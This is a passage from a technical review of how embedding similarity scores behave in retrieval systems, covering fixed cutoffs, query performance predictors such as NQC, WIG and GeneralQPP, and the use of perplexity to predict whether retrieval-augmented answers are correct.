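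In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion thread about the E5 model, a user called karmiq compared the word "cat" with three other words. E5 gave cosines of 0.90 for "mouse", 0.88 for "house" and 0.87 for "clock", while another model, MiniLM, gave 0.31, 0.26 and 0.04. Both models rank the words in the same order, but someone who saw only E5's 0.87 could easily conclude that cats and clocks are closely related. One of E5's developers replied that models in MiniLM's family use a temperature of 0.05 by default, and that a lower temperature pushes cosines into a narrow range but had improved ranking in preliminary experiments. Compressed scores can thus be a side effect of training a retriever to rank better.

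A low temperature explains why a band of scores can be narrow, but not why it lies near the top of the scale. If a model spread its embeddings evenly in all directions, their average would be close to zero, and so would the cosine of two unrelated texts. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 models. The length of the average vector, μ, ranged from 0.19 to 0.86 across the models, so the embeddings of many models cluster on one side of the space.

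For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine of two random sentences is the square of that length:

$$\text{average of } (e \cdot e') = \mu \cdot \mu = \lVert \mu \rVert^2$$

This gives about 0.04 for the least crowded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and 0.74 for the most crowded, e5-small. In OpenAI's sample response, the transport guidelines scored 0.75. From e5-small, that would be about what two random Wikipedia sentences get. (The 38 models are not a representative sample, because Ren and colleagues deliberately added crowded ones.)

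Crowding can also make one query's scores generally higher than another's. A query's average score over a whole collection is q · μ, where μ is now the average embedding of the collection's passages. If a query points in nearly the same direction as μ, all its scores tend to be high, whether or not the collection contains an answer.

A model whose embeddings are crowded together can still rank texts well. When Ren and colleagues removed the part of every embedding that lies along μ, average test results changed by less than one percentage point for the five models they studied most closely. But in a crowded model, only a small range near the top of the scale is left for telling texts apart. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that texts on the same subject typically have cosines within 0.05 to 0.10 of each other, even if they express opposite opinions.

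### What a cosine of 0.8 means

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six open embedding models on the same 1,379 pairs of sentences, which people had rated for similarity. The ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 with three older models, but only about 0.2 with e5-base and gte-base.

The table gives the results of accepting every pair with a cosine of at least 0.8. People gave 24.5% of the pairs a rating that high.

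| Model | Spearman's ρ with human ratings | Pairs accepted | Accepted pairs that people rated 0.8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

With gte-base, the cutoff keeps nearly all the pairs that people consider very similar, but these make up less than a third of the pairs it accepts. With all-mpnet, the cutoff rejects nearly half of the very similar pairs. Yet gte-base's ranking of the pairs is closer to people's than all-mpnet's is, and e5-base's is the closest of all. A developer therefore can't tell from how well a model ranks pairs whether its values are easy to interpret.

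The models' scores differed most for unrelated sentences. For pairs that people rated below 0.1, the scores of two models differed by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.08 for near-paraphrases. This is a problem for an agent because it would have to use the low end of the scale to recognize that a search had found nothing useful.

All six models ranked the sentence pairs much as people did, even though each pair consists of different sentences. Training may leave the level of the scores open in theory, as the constant-shift argument suggests, but in practice the levels are far from random, at least for short sentences. They could vary more for questions paired with longer passages, which Tacheny's test did not include. A human rating of 0.763 is a degree of similarity, not a 76.3% chance of anything, and the same is true of the converted scores that Tacheny proposes as a remedy.

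### What happens to a fixed cutoff

The same top score of 0.85 can accompany a successful search or a failed one, as Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt point out in *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026). Fixed cutoffs on raw scores are nevertheless common in RAG toolkits. A developer who tunes a cutoff on real examples can get reasonable results, but may have to retune it whenever part of the system changes.

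A similarity cutoff chosen for one embedding model may not work for another. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) used embeddings to find sentences that contain a given folklore motif, such as a viper with a human face. The researchers set each model's cutoff halfway between the average cosine of matching sentences and that of non-matching ones. The cutoffs were 0.25 for NV-Embed, 0.32 for Jina, 0.46 for Gemini, 0.73 for Mistral and 0.77 for T5. Jina and T5 performed about equally well with their own cutoffs. But Jina's cutoff would be useless for T5, because measurements by Ren and colleagues imply that two random sentences have an average cosine of about 0.71 with that T5 model. Training T5 further on the researchers' own examples lowered its cutoff from 0.77 to 0.45, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents can't keep the old cutoff either.

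*An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (Talukder, Alam and Azim, 2026) reports a similar spread in searches for reusable code. The best cutoff ranged from 0.528 for MPNet to 0.915 for E5-small. The exact values are uncertain because the collection had only 184 functions, but the difference is too large to ignore.

An agent may also have several search tools that use different embedding models. Merging their results by raw score would favor the model whose scores are generally higher. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) shows how combining scores from different models can mislead. The study tested whether a measure based on cosine similarity predicts how well a model can apply in one language what it learned in another. On one task, higher values went with better results within each of three models. Pooling all 396 language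 pairs across the models made the correlation negative (−0.18), because the model with the highest values had the worst results.

Changing the language may affect scores less than expected, at least for some multilingual models. Ren and colleagues measured the length of a large E5 model's average vector and found it was 0.849 for English sentences and 0.843 for a mix of ten languages, including Chinese and Arabic. This suggests that unrelated texts score about as high in the mix as in English. It doesn't show whether the same is true of relevant passages, or whether an English question and a Korean passage score like two English texts.

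Adding an instruction before the text had a much larger effect on the same model. Some embedding models accept a short description of the task, such as a request to classify the text that follows. With that instruction, the length rose to 0.926, which means the average cosine between two random sentences rose from 0.72 to 0.86 when both carried the instruction. A cutoff of 0.80 would therefore reject the average random pair without the instruction but accept it with the instruction, even though the model and sentences are the same. An instruction for web search had little effect, with a length of 0.861.

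Passage length can also affect scores. Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrievers tend to prefer short passages, so splitting the same documents into smaller chunks may raise some scores without adding any information. Long chunks can be cut off. Multilingual-E5-base reads only the first 512 tokens of a text, according to its Hugging Face model card. If a developer gave it chunks of 800 tokens, OpenAI's default, the model would ignore roughly the last third of each, and an answer there would not affect the score.

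Adding documents doesn't change the existing cosine scores, since each depends only on the query and one passage. But the top score can only stay the same or rise, because any new passage might score higher. Suppose each irrelevant passage has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the cutoff for a given query, independently of the others. In a collection of 10,000 irrelevant passages, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. In a collection of a million, it is more than 99.9%. These figures are rough because real passages aren't independent. Still, a cutoff that reliably catches unanswerable questions in a small pilot could catch almost none of them after a company loads the rest of its files.

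## How well do scores predict whether a search succeeded?

Even if a score isn't a probability, an agent could use it to decide which searches to repeat if successful searches usually scored higher than failed ones. Researchers have worked on this problem for more than two decades under the name query performance prediction (QPP), the task of estimating how good a search result is without human relevance judgments. They have found that the top similarity score alone is only slightly better than guessing. Methods that use the whole pattern of scores can do much better, but often only on the kind of collection they were trained or tuned on.

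Success here means that the search found relevant passages, whether or not a model then answers correctly.

### From word counts to score patterns

Steve Cronen-Townsend, Yun Zhou and Bruce Croft published one of the first predictors, the clarity score, in 2002. It compares the words in the top results with the words in the whole collection. A search for "jaguar" that returns pages about cars, cats and a football team produces a more ordinary mix of words than one that returns only pages about cats. The formula is

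$$\text{Clarity} = \sum_{w} P(w \mid R)\,\log_2 \frac{P(w \mid R)}{P(w \mid C)}$$

where P(w | R) is how often the word w occurs in the top results and P(w | C) is how often it occurs in the collection. If "woodchuck" makes up 2% of the words in the results and 0.001% of those in the collection, it adds 0.02 × log₂(2,000), or about 0.22. A word that is equally common in both adds nothing. Vlachou and Macdonald (2023), in *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction*, explain the reasoning: the collection as a whole stands in for irrelevant text, so results that differ more from it are more likely to be good. A search that returns ten pages about the wrong kind of jaguar would also get a high clarity score, though.

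Clarity requires the text of the results. Several later predictors use little more than the scores, which makes them almost free to compute. Veselý (2026), in *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, gives standard formulas for two of them, WIG (weighted information gain) and NQC (normalized query commitment). The simplest predictor, MaxScore, is just the top score:

$$\text{MaxScore} = s_1$$

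$$\text{WIG} = \frac{\mu - s_C}{\sqrt{|q|}}$$

$$\text{NQC} = \frac{1}{s_C}\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\mu)^2}$$

Here s₁ to s_k are the top k scores in descending order, μ is their average and |q| is the number of words in the query. The baseline s_C was originally the score of the collection treated as one long document. For a dense retriever, it can be the query's average similarity to all passages.

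WIG measures how far the average of the top scores is above that baseline. NQC measures how widely the top scores are spread, on the theory that passages that truly match should stand out from the rest. Training can leave each query's overall score level undetermined, and both measures partly avoid the resulting problem. Adding a constant to all of one query's scores raises MaxScore by that constant but leaves WIG unchanged, because the average and the baseline rise by the same amount. The spread of the top scores doesn't change either, but NQC does, because it divides that spread by s_C.

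Suppose two searches return these top five scores:

- Search A: 0.84, 0.74, 0.72, 0.71, 0.69
- Search B: 0.84, 0.835, 0.83, 0.83, 0.825

If both queries have four words and a baseline of 0.60, the predictors give the following values.

| Predictor | Search A | Search B | Better search, according to the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxScore | 0.84 | 0.84 | tie |
| WIG | 0.070 | 0.116 | B |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.053 | 0.005 | A |
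| NQC | 0.088 | 0.0085 | A |

An agent that looks only at the top score can't tell these searches apart, and WIG and NQC rank them in opposite order. Either ranking could be right. Search A might have found the one policy file that covers woodchucks, while search B found five vaguely related pages. But search B's flat scores could also come from five pages that all state the woodchuck limit. Veselý shows real searches in which several pages were relevant and the first and tenth scores differed by less than 0.05.

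Experts disagree about whether a large or small spread in scores is the sign of a good query. The usual explanation is that a large spread is, but *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean and colleagues, 2025) says a small one is. The paper's own data support the usual explanation, because wherever NQC, a measure of this spread, had a clear effect, a larger spread went with better results.

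### Predictors for dense retrievers

A dense retriever has an embedding for every passage, so a predictor can also check how similar the results are to each other. Vlachou and Macdonald compared the top 100 passages for the best and worst queries in one test set. For the best query, the passages near the top were much more alike than those further down. For the worst query, the contrast was weaker. They turned this observation into a predictor called A-Pair-Ratio, which starts by giving every pair of results a value:

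$$A_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,(q \cdot d_i)\,(q \cdot d_j)$$

The value is high when two passages are close to each other and both are close to the query. The predictor then divides the average for pairs near the top by the average for pairs near the bottom:

$$\text{A-Pair-Ratio} = \frac{\text{average } A_{ij} \text{ among the top results}}{\text{average } A_{ij} \text{ among the lower results}}$$

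If the three similarities are typically 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 near the top of the results and 0.7 each near the bottom, their products are 0.576 and 0.343, and the ratio is about 1.7. A ratio near 1 would mean that the top results are no more coherent than the lower ones.

The name Dense-QPP belongs to two different methods. One adds random noise to the query's embedding, searches again and compares the two result lists, as Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models*, describe:

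$$\text{Dense-QPP} = \text{similarity}\big(\text{results for } q,\ \text{results for } q + \text{noise}\big)$$

One method changes the query slightly and treats the original result as fragile if the search then returns different passages. The other keeps the query the same and measures the volume of the region around the embeddings. A small volume means the embeddings are close together. The two methods could easily give conflicting results for the same search.

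BERT-QPP trains BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict a measure of search quality from the text of the query and the top passage, without using the scores. The more thorough version processes both texts together, as a reranker does.

Vlachou and Macdonald tested these predictors on two dense retrievers, ANCE and TCT-ColBERT, using web questions from two annual competitions (43 from 2019 and 54 from 2020). They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages come earlier in the top ten. The table shows Kendall's τ, which, like Spearman's ρ, compares two rankings. τ is the share of query pairs that a predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

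| Predictor | ANCE, 2019 | ANCE, 2020 | TCT-ColBERT, 2019 | TCT-ColBERT, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxScore | 0.316 | 0.285 | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| NQC | 0.463 | 0.082 | 0.243 | 0.246 |
| A-Pair-Ratio | 0.403 | 0.270 | 0.259 | 0.363 |
| BERT-QPP | 0.117 | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.173 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.463 means NQC ordered 73% of the pairs correctly, and 0.082 means 54%. The retriever and collection were the same in both years, and only the questions changed. Some of the difference is probably chance, because there were so few questions, but a developer who had tested NQC only on the 2019 questions would have badly misjudged how well it worked on the other year's.

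BERT-QPP did worst in all four columns, even though it is the only one of these predictors that requires training and reads text. Vlachou and Macdonald also tried an ordinary reranker's score for the top passage, which predicted quality better than BERT-QPP in three of the four cases. They recommend using the computing power to rerank the results instead.

### The top score on hard questions

Abdallah and colleagues provide the broadest test of the top score alone, with 14 retrievers and the 12 tasks of a benchmark called BRIGHT. Its 1,398 questions require reasoning to connect them with the relevant documents. Many come from Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as biology and economics, and others involve programming puzzles or mathematical theorems. The researchers counted a search as successful if a relevant document appeared in the top 10, then computed how well the top score separated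 successes from failures. These are the results for half of the retrievers:

| Retriever | Ranking quality (nDCG@10) | AUROC of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Diver | 0.294 | 0.584 |
| ReasonIR | 0.241 | 0.555 |
| GTE-Qwen1.5 | 0.225 | 0.594 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.179 | 0.546 |
| SBERT | 0.149 | 0.544 |
| BM25 | 0.145 | 0.602 |
| Contriever | 0.111 | 0.575 |

Diver ranks documents about twice as well as BM25, but its top score is no better at predicting success. BM25's top score predicts success slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Of all 14 retrievers, ReasonIR has the second-best ranking and Contriever has the worst, but Contriever's top score predicts success better than ReasonIR's. Under stricter and looser definitions of success, from the top 5 to the top 50, every AUROC was between 0.508 and 0.611.

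This pattern is unsurprising given how retrievers are trained. Training rewards the correct order of results within one query, which nDCG measures, while AUROC compares the top scores of different queries.

Scores with an AUROC of 0.60 are of little use for setting a cutoff. If the scores of successful and failed searches follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that accepts 90% of the successful searches also accepts about 82% of the failed ones. An agent that repeated every search below the cutoff would catch fewer than one in five failures. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that no retriever they tested is reliable enough for this kind of automatic routing without some form of calibration.

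### A predictor that does much better

Veselý's thesis reports much more encouraging results. It grew out of a project to build a question-answering system for the Czech nuclear regulator, which can't send its documents to outside companies and wants to know when a search has failed before a model writes an answer. Veselý's predictor, GeneralQPP, computes 24 features for each search:

- Fifteen describe the pattern of the top scores, such as the gap between the first and tenth, or the average of the top three minus the average of ranks 11 to 30.
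- Five describe the query's text, such as its number of words and their average length.
- Four describe the query's similarity to the whole collection, including its average.

A small neural network then learns from labeled examples which combinations of features are associated with successful searches. The main test used ViDoRe V3, a benchmark with 14,514 queries about page images from eight domains, including finance, pharmaceuticals and physics. A search counted as successful if the top 10 results included a page that fully answers the query, so the label is closer to sufficiency than to relevance. GeneralQPP reached an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.835 for a similar model trained on 18 older features, including NQC and WIG.

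This is consistent with the BRIGHT results, because the improvement comes from using more information than the top score and from training on labeled examples. ViDoRe does not appear to be easier, since the top score alone gets an AUROC of only 0.593 there, well within the range that Abdallah and colleagues found. The table partly separates the effect of the extra information from the effect of training.

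| Predictor on ViDoRe V3 | Labeled queries used for training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | none | 0.593 |
| GeneralQPP | from the seven other domains | 0.706 |
| GeneralQPP | from all eight domains, one shared model | 0.771 |
| 18 older features | from the same domain | 0.835 |
| GeneralQPP | from the same domain | 0.856 |

Reaching the headline figure requires a separate model for each domain, trained on more than a thousand labeled queries about the same documents. GeneralQPP loses more than half of its lead over the top score on domains it wasn't trained on. The 0.771 is not quite comparable with the other figures because it comes from ranking the queries of all domains together, which is harder. Veselý's 13-feature version reached 0.719 on unseen domains, but he chose the features using the same test, so that figure is probably too high.

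Assuming the same bell curves as before, a cutoff that accepts 90% of successful searches would also accept about 41% of failed ones at an AUROC of 0.856, and about 70% at 0.706. So a company that labels a thousand of its own queries could filter out more than half of its failed searches, but should expect to filter out less than a third without those labels.

The two studies also differ in how a search can fail. Every BRIGHT question has relevant documents in the collection, so a search fails only by missing them. In ViDoRe, a search can also fail because no page fully answers the query. Veselý's second test shows how much this can matter. GPT-4o wrote 1,510 questions for 517 pages of Czech nuclear regulations. The pages don't answer 500 of those questions. The table gives AUROC for two tasks.

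| Predictor | Telling answerable questions from the 500 others | Telling found pages from missed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.489 | 0.665 |
| 18 older features | 0.922 | 0.734 |
| GeneralQPP | 0.949 | 0.734 |

GeneralQPP was excellent at recognizing questions that the collection couldn't answer, which tend to produce flat, low scores. It was much less good at recognizing when the search had missed a page that was there. BRIGHT contains only failures of this harder kind. (The second column is uncertain, since the test set included only 28 missed pages.)

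The top score did not help identify unanswerable questions. When no page has the answer, some page still ranks first, as in the woodchuck example without the policy file, and its score may be no lower than that of a correct page for another question.

GPT-4o's questions may have made the first task too easy. In one of Veselý's examples, an unanswerable question has an average word length of 7.4 characters, compared with 5.3 and 6.0 for answerable ones. GeneralQPP uses word length as a feature, so it could partly be detecting how GPT-4o writes unanswerable questions. This can't explain most of the result, though, because the 18 older features come almost entirely from the scores and still reach 0.922. Veselý says the most important missing check is a test on real users' questions, which might be harder to classify. All the results come from one embedding model.

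### Does a predictor work on other collections?

The drop from 0.856 to 0.706 on unseen domains fits a broader pattern in which a predictor's accuracy can vary widely between collections. Chifu and colleagues tested ten predictors on four standard collections of news, government documents and web pages. They measured Pearson's r, which runs from -1 to 1 and indicates how closely two quantities follow a straight line. With BM25 as the search method, NQC's correlation with search quality was 0.354 on the news collection, 0.380 on the collection of government web pages, and close to zero (0.067 and -0.010) on the two general web collections.

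Chifu and colleagues analyzed all their correlations together and estimated that the choice of collection accounts for about 41% of the variation and the choice of search method for about 2%. They computed NQC and similar predictors from BM25's scores even when predicting the results of a neural search method, so the results provide little evidence about how well a dense retriever's own scores predict its success.

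The correlation also depends on the details of the setup. The fourth collection in this study uses the same 97 web questions as Vlachou and Macdonald's experiments. For BM25, Chifu and colleagues found a τ of -0.005 between NQC and search quality, while Vlachou and Macdonald found 0.281 for the 2019 questions and 0.438 for the 2020 ones. The studies measured quality a little differently, and Vlachou and Macdonald tuned the number of top scores that NQC uses, trying values from 5 to 1,000. It isn't clear which difference matters most, but a developer can't assume that a published correlation will hold under different settings.

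Combining predictors helped somewhat. On the news collection, regression models that used several predictors reached correlations of about 0.5, so they explained roughly a quarter of the variation in search quality. Their predictions were off by about 0.17 on average, compared with an average quality of 0.51.

Chifu and colleagues also tested using such predictions to make decisions, as an agent would want to do. One decision was whether to expand a query by adding words from the first results and searching again. Another was whether to use BM25 or SPLADE, a neural method that also matches related words. The table shows the average search quality (nDCG) on the news collection.

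| Policy | Expand the query or not | BM25 or SPLADE |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 0.5322 | 0.5106 |
| Always the second option | 0.5106 | 0.4517 |
| Best choice using predictors | 0.5325 | 0.5121 |
| Perfect choice for every query | 0.5393 | 0.5476 |

Using the predictors to decide when to expand a query scored only 0.0003 higher than expanding every query. Choosing between BM25 and SPLADE leaves more room for improvement, since a perfect choice would add 0.037, but the predictors achieved only 4% of that. A predictor can therefore have a statistically reliable correlation with search quality and still be nearly useless for deciding how to search. That decision depends on which of two searches will work better for the same query, and most queries that are hard for one method are probably hard for the other too.

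### Asking a language model to judge the results

A different approach is to have a language model read the passages. QPP-GenRE, the method that Meng and colleagues developed, works in two steps. First, a model labels each of the top passages "relevant" or "irrelevant". Then the program treats these labels as if people had made them and computes whatever quality measure the developer wants. The simplest is reciprocal rank:

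$$\text{RR@10} = \frac{1}{\text{rank of the first passage labeled relevant}}$$

If the model rejects the first two passages and accepts the third, the predicted value is 1/3. If it rejects all ten, the value is 0.

Predicting nDCG is harder because it compares the ranking with an ideal one, and finding the ideal ranking would require judging the entire collection. Meng and colleagues use only the passages that the model has judged:

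$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG of the actual order}}{\text{DCG of the best order}}, \qquad \text{DCG} = r_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} \frac{r_i}{\log_2 i}$$

Here r is 1 for a passage labeled relevant and 0 otherwise. If only the second and third of five passages are relevant, the DCG is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. Moving them to the top would give a DCG of 2, so the predicted nDCG is 1.63 / 2 = 0.82. This shortcut can overstate how well a search did because it doesn't penalize the search for missing relevant passages.

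Meng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model from 2023, on human relevance labels and used it to predict BM25's reciprocal rank on four sets of web questions. The predictions' correlations with the true values were 0.538, 0.560, 0.524 and 0.350. The best other predictor on each set reached 0.317, 0.335, 0.339 and 0.253. Those other predictors included NQC, WIG, clarity and several trained models.

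Judging the passages one at a time was important. When the researchers asked LLaMA-7B for a single quality score for the whole list, the correlations ranged from -0.241 to 0.008. Fine-tuning the model for this task raised them only to between -0.038 and 0.228. Separate labels also make errors easier to trace, because a developer can see which passage the model misjudged.

This may help explain why a language model did poorly in Veselý's main test. The model, which had 35 billion parameters (3 billion active at a time), rated from 0 to 100 whether the top ten pages together were sufficient. Its AUROC on ViDoRe was 0.649, below GeneralQPP's 0.706 on unseen domains. It also took 6.3 seconds per query, while GeneralQPP took 2 milliseconds. A stronger model, or one that judged each page separately, might do better. Meng and colleagues found that their own method generally improved with newer models.

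The language model did much better on the Czech regulations, with an AUROC of 0.876 for successful searches, but it too readily accepted pages on a related subject. Veselý set each method's cutoff to accept 90% of ordinary answerable questions. At those cutoffs, the language model accepted 28% of the unanswerable questions and GeneralQPP accepted 12%. A predictor that combined the two accepted only 6%, so the pattern of scores contains some information that the model didn't get from reading the pages. On ViDoRe, however, adding the language model to GeneralQPP didn't clearly improve the results.

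### Checking similar queries

The wording of a query may be unusually lucky or unlucky, so another way to improve a prediction is to look at other queries with the same purpose. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *RAQG-QPP*, build on an existing formula that averages the predictions for a query Q and its variants Q′:

$$\phi^{+}(Q) = (1-\lambda)\,\phi(Q) + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{Q'} \sigma(Q,Q')\,\phi(Q')}{\sum_{Q'} \sigma(Q,Q')}$$

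φ is any basic predictor, such as NQC, and λ sets how much the variants count. The weight σ is higher for variants whose search results overlap more with those of the original query. For example, the original query might have an NQC of 0.09, while two variants with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 have values of 0.03 and 0.05. The variants' weighted average is 0.037, so with λ at 0.5 the prediction falls from 0.09 to 0.063. The variants' lower values suggest more caution than the original query's NQC alone would.

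Good variants of a query are hard to find. For the question "how are some sharks warm blooded?", the closest match in a log of real Bing queries was about snakes. Tian and colleagues take the document known to be relevant to each matching query and use it to search the log again. For the shark question, this second search found a query about the predators of whale sharks. A language model can then use the logged queries as examples for writing new variants. The method predicted the quality of neural rankings up to 30% better than the best earlier method based on query variants.

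In their main experiments, Tian and colleagues run the query variants through BM25 even when predicting the success of a neural system. They do this partly for speed and partly because predictors such as NQC can be unreliable with neural systems, whose scores often have fixed limits. BM25's scores for several similar queries may therefore be more informative than the neural system's own scores. An agent that rephrases its question and searches again already produces such variants, though each extra search takes time.

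## How well do scores predict whether the answer is correct?

Predicting a correct answer is harder than predicting a successful search, because the language model may misread a good passage or answer correctly without one. In tests with a single search, the top similarity score separates correct answers from wrong ones only a little better than guessing. The model's confidence in its answer is usually a better guide, and the best predictors compare the answers a model gives with and without the passages.

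### The top score and the final answer

The study behind the NBA example is the most direct test. Tian and colleagues took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short answers from Wikipedia. They retrieved passages in three ways: BM25 alone, BM25 followed by the reranker MonoT5, and the dense retriever E5. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, answered each question in at most five words, once with passages and once without. The researchers graded the answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with a reference answer. With two passages, the average grade was 0.33 for BM25, 0.40 for MonoT5 and 0.48 for E5.

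They then tried to predict the quality of the answer with passages, and utility, which is how much better that answer is than the one without passages. The table gives Spearman's ρ for each predictor.

| Predictor | Quality: BM25 | Quality: MonoT5 | Quality: E5 | Utility: BM25 | Utility: MonoT5 | Utility: E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| NQC | 0.06 | -0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 | -0.06 | 0.10 |
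| Dense-QPP (volume) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A-Pair-Ratio | 0.14 | -0.05 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| BERT-QPP | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No predictor is best in every setting. A-Pair-Ratio is the best predictor for E5 but is useless after reranking, where higher NQC scores go with fewer correct answers. The test set is large enough that gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

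Suppose half of an agent's answers are good, and it acts only on the half with the higher top scores. If scores and answer quality both follow bell curves, a ρ of 0.23 means that about 58% of the answers it acts on are good, compared with 42% of those it holds back. Combining all five predictors in a regression raises ρ to 0.30 for E5, but raises the 58% only to 60%. These percentages are rough because many word-overlap grades are exactly 0 or 1. A difference this size might help a company decide which of ten thousand answers a person should check first, but it barely changes the odds that any single answer is good.

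### Perplexity

The language model produces a signal of its own. Each time it writes a token, it first assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Perplexity summarizes how probable the tokens it actually wrote were:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where p_i is the probability of the i-th token and N is the number of tokens. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, its perplexity is 1.32. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it is 2.55. The minimum is 1, for a model that is certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 is what a model would get by choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

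Tian and colleagues apply this formula to the model's answer, to get answer perplexity, and to the retrieved passages given the question, to get context perplexity. Context perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the passages' text. They suggest that the NBA passage would have high context perplexity because the model can't easily connect it to the question without the player's name. Unlike answer perplexity, context perplexity can be calculated before the model writes anything.

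These are the results for E5 with two passages, with the sign of perplexity reversed so that higher values mean more certainty:

| Signals | ρ with answer quality | ρ with utility |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Five retrieval predictors | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Retrieval predictors and context perplexity | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Answer perplexity alone | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Retrieval predictors and answer perplexity | 0.39 | 0.25 |
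| All of these, plus readability and document quality | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Answer perplexity alone predicts answer quality about as well as the five retrieval predictors together. Combining perplexity with those predictors improves the prediction considerably, so the retriever's scores carry some information that perplexity doesn't. In the example of the agent that acts on half of its answers, the combination raises the share of those answers that are good to about 63%.

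Context perplexity helped more with BM25, raising the correlation with answer quality (ρ) from 0.25 to 0.28. *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a similar measure, which is how much the document raises the question's probability under the model. This measure also correlates with accuracy, and a developer can use it to choose between prompts without knowing the answer.

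A model can be certain of a wrong answer when its evidence is wrong. For example, a model that reads a passage altered to name Anne Archer as the singer may repeat her name with near-perfect confidence. More generally, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) found that existing methods for estimating a model's uncertainty don't reliably indicate correctness when the prompt includes retrieved text.

### Why utility is harder to predict

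The retriever has no information about what the model already knows. It can give a score of 0.85 both to a passage that names the capital of France and to one that names the director of an obscure film. The model answers both questions correctly, but it needed only the second passage, so that passage has a utility of 1 and the first has a utility of 0.

Answer perplexity doesn't solve this problem, because it can be equally low whether the answer comes from the model's training or from a retrieved passage. That is probably why perplexity's correlation with utility (0.15) is lower than its correlation with quality (0.29). High similarity scores may even be more common for famous subjects, which many passages discuss and which are most likely to be covered in the model's training.

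An agent needs to know the quality of an answer to decide whether to trust it, and the utility of a search to decide whether it was worth making. A score that helps somewhat with the first decision may help very little with the second.

### More passages, weaker retrieval signals

Tian and colleagues repeated the E5 test with up to ten passages. As the number of passages grew, predictions of quality and utility became less accurate if they used only information available before the answer, while predictions from answer perplexity became more accurate. With ten passages, answer perplexity alone predicted nearly as well as all the predictors combined.

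The researchers attribute the decline to the difficulty of analyzing long contexts. Retrieval predictors treat the passages as separate items, but the model reads them together, so one passage can supply a name missing from another or contradict it. Another, simpler reason may be that the top score describes only one passage, which is half of a two-passage context but a tenth of a ten-passage one. If the first passage is useless but the seventh has the answer, the model can still answer correctly.

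Many systems give the model more than two passages. OpenAI's search, for example, returns up to ten chunks by default. The correlation of 0.23 probably overstates how well the top score would predict whether the answer is correct in such systems.

### Predicting text completion

Retrieval signals seem to be better predictors when the task is to continue a text rather than to answer a question. In *Predicting RAG Performance for Text Completion*, Huly tried to predict how much retrieved passages reduce the model's perplexity on the actual continuation. For example, if perplexity falls from 20 without passages to 16 with them, retrieval has helped.

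Predictors trained for this task did much better than standard ones designed for search engines. Combining the trained predictors with signals from the model's next-token probabilities worked better than using those signals alone. Similarly, answer perplexity and retrieval predictors complement each other in question answering. For deciding only whether to use retrieval, the trained predictors worked as well as the signals from the model.

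That last result may depend on what the model is predicting. A passage in the same style and on the same subject as a text can make many of the text's next words more probable, even if the passage contains no fact the model lacked. Similarity scores plausibly measure this kind of help quite well. But a short answer often depends on one name or date, and a passage that shares the question's vocabulary may not contain it.

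### Removing the passages and comparing the answers

Another way to judge an answer is to change the model's input and see how the output changes. The Rowen method does this by rephrasing the question. Another option is to remove the retrieved passages, which shows directly whether they affected the answer.

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested predictors of this kind. Carmel and Kurland had also worked on the text-completion study. They used two small models, Falcon-3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three sets of factual questions, with 3,600 test questions from each. Their target is close to utility but uses a ratio:

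$$\text{gain} = \ln \frac{\text{quality with passages}}{\text{quality without passages}}$$

An improvement from 0.4 to 0.8 is a gain of 0.69, and no change is a gain of 0. The full formula adds a tiny constant to both qualities to avoid dividing by zero. Most gains were close to zero, and on HotpotQA, the passages made the answer worse for more than 30% of questions.

The table shows Pearson correlations between predicted and actual gain when E5 retrieved the passages. The ranges cover both models, all three datasets and three measures of quality.

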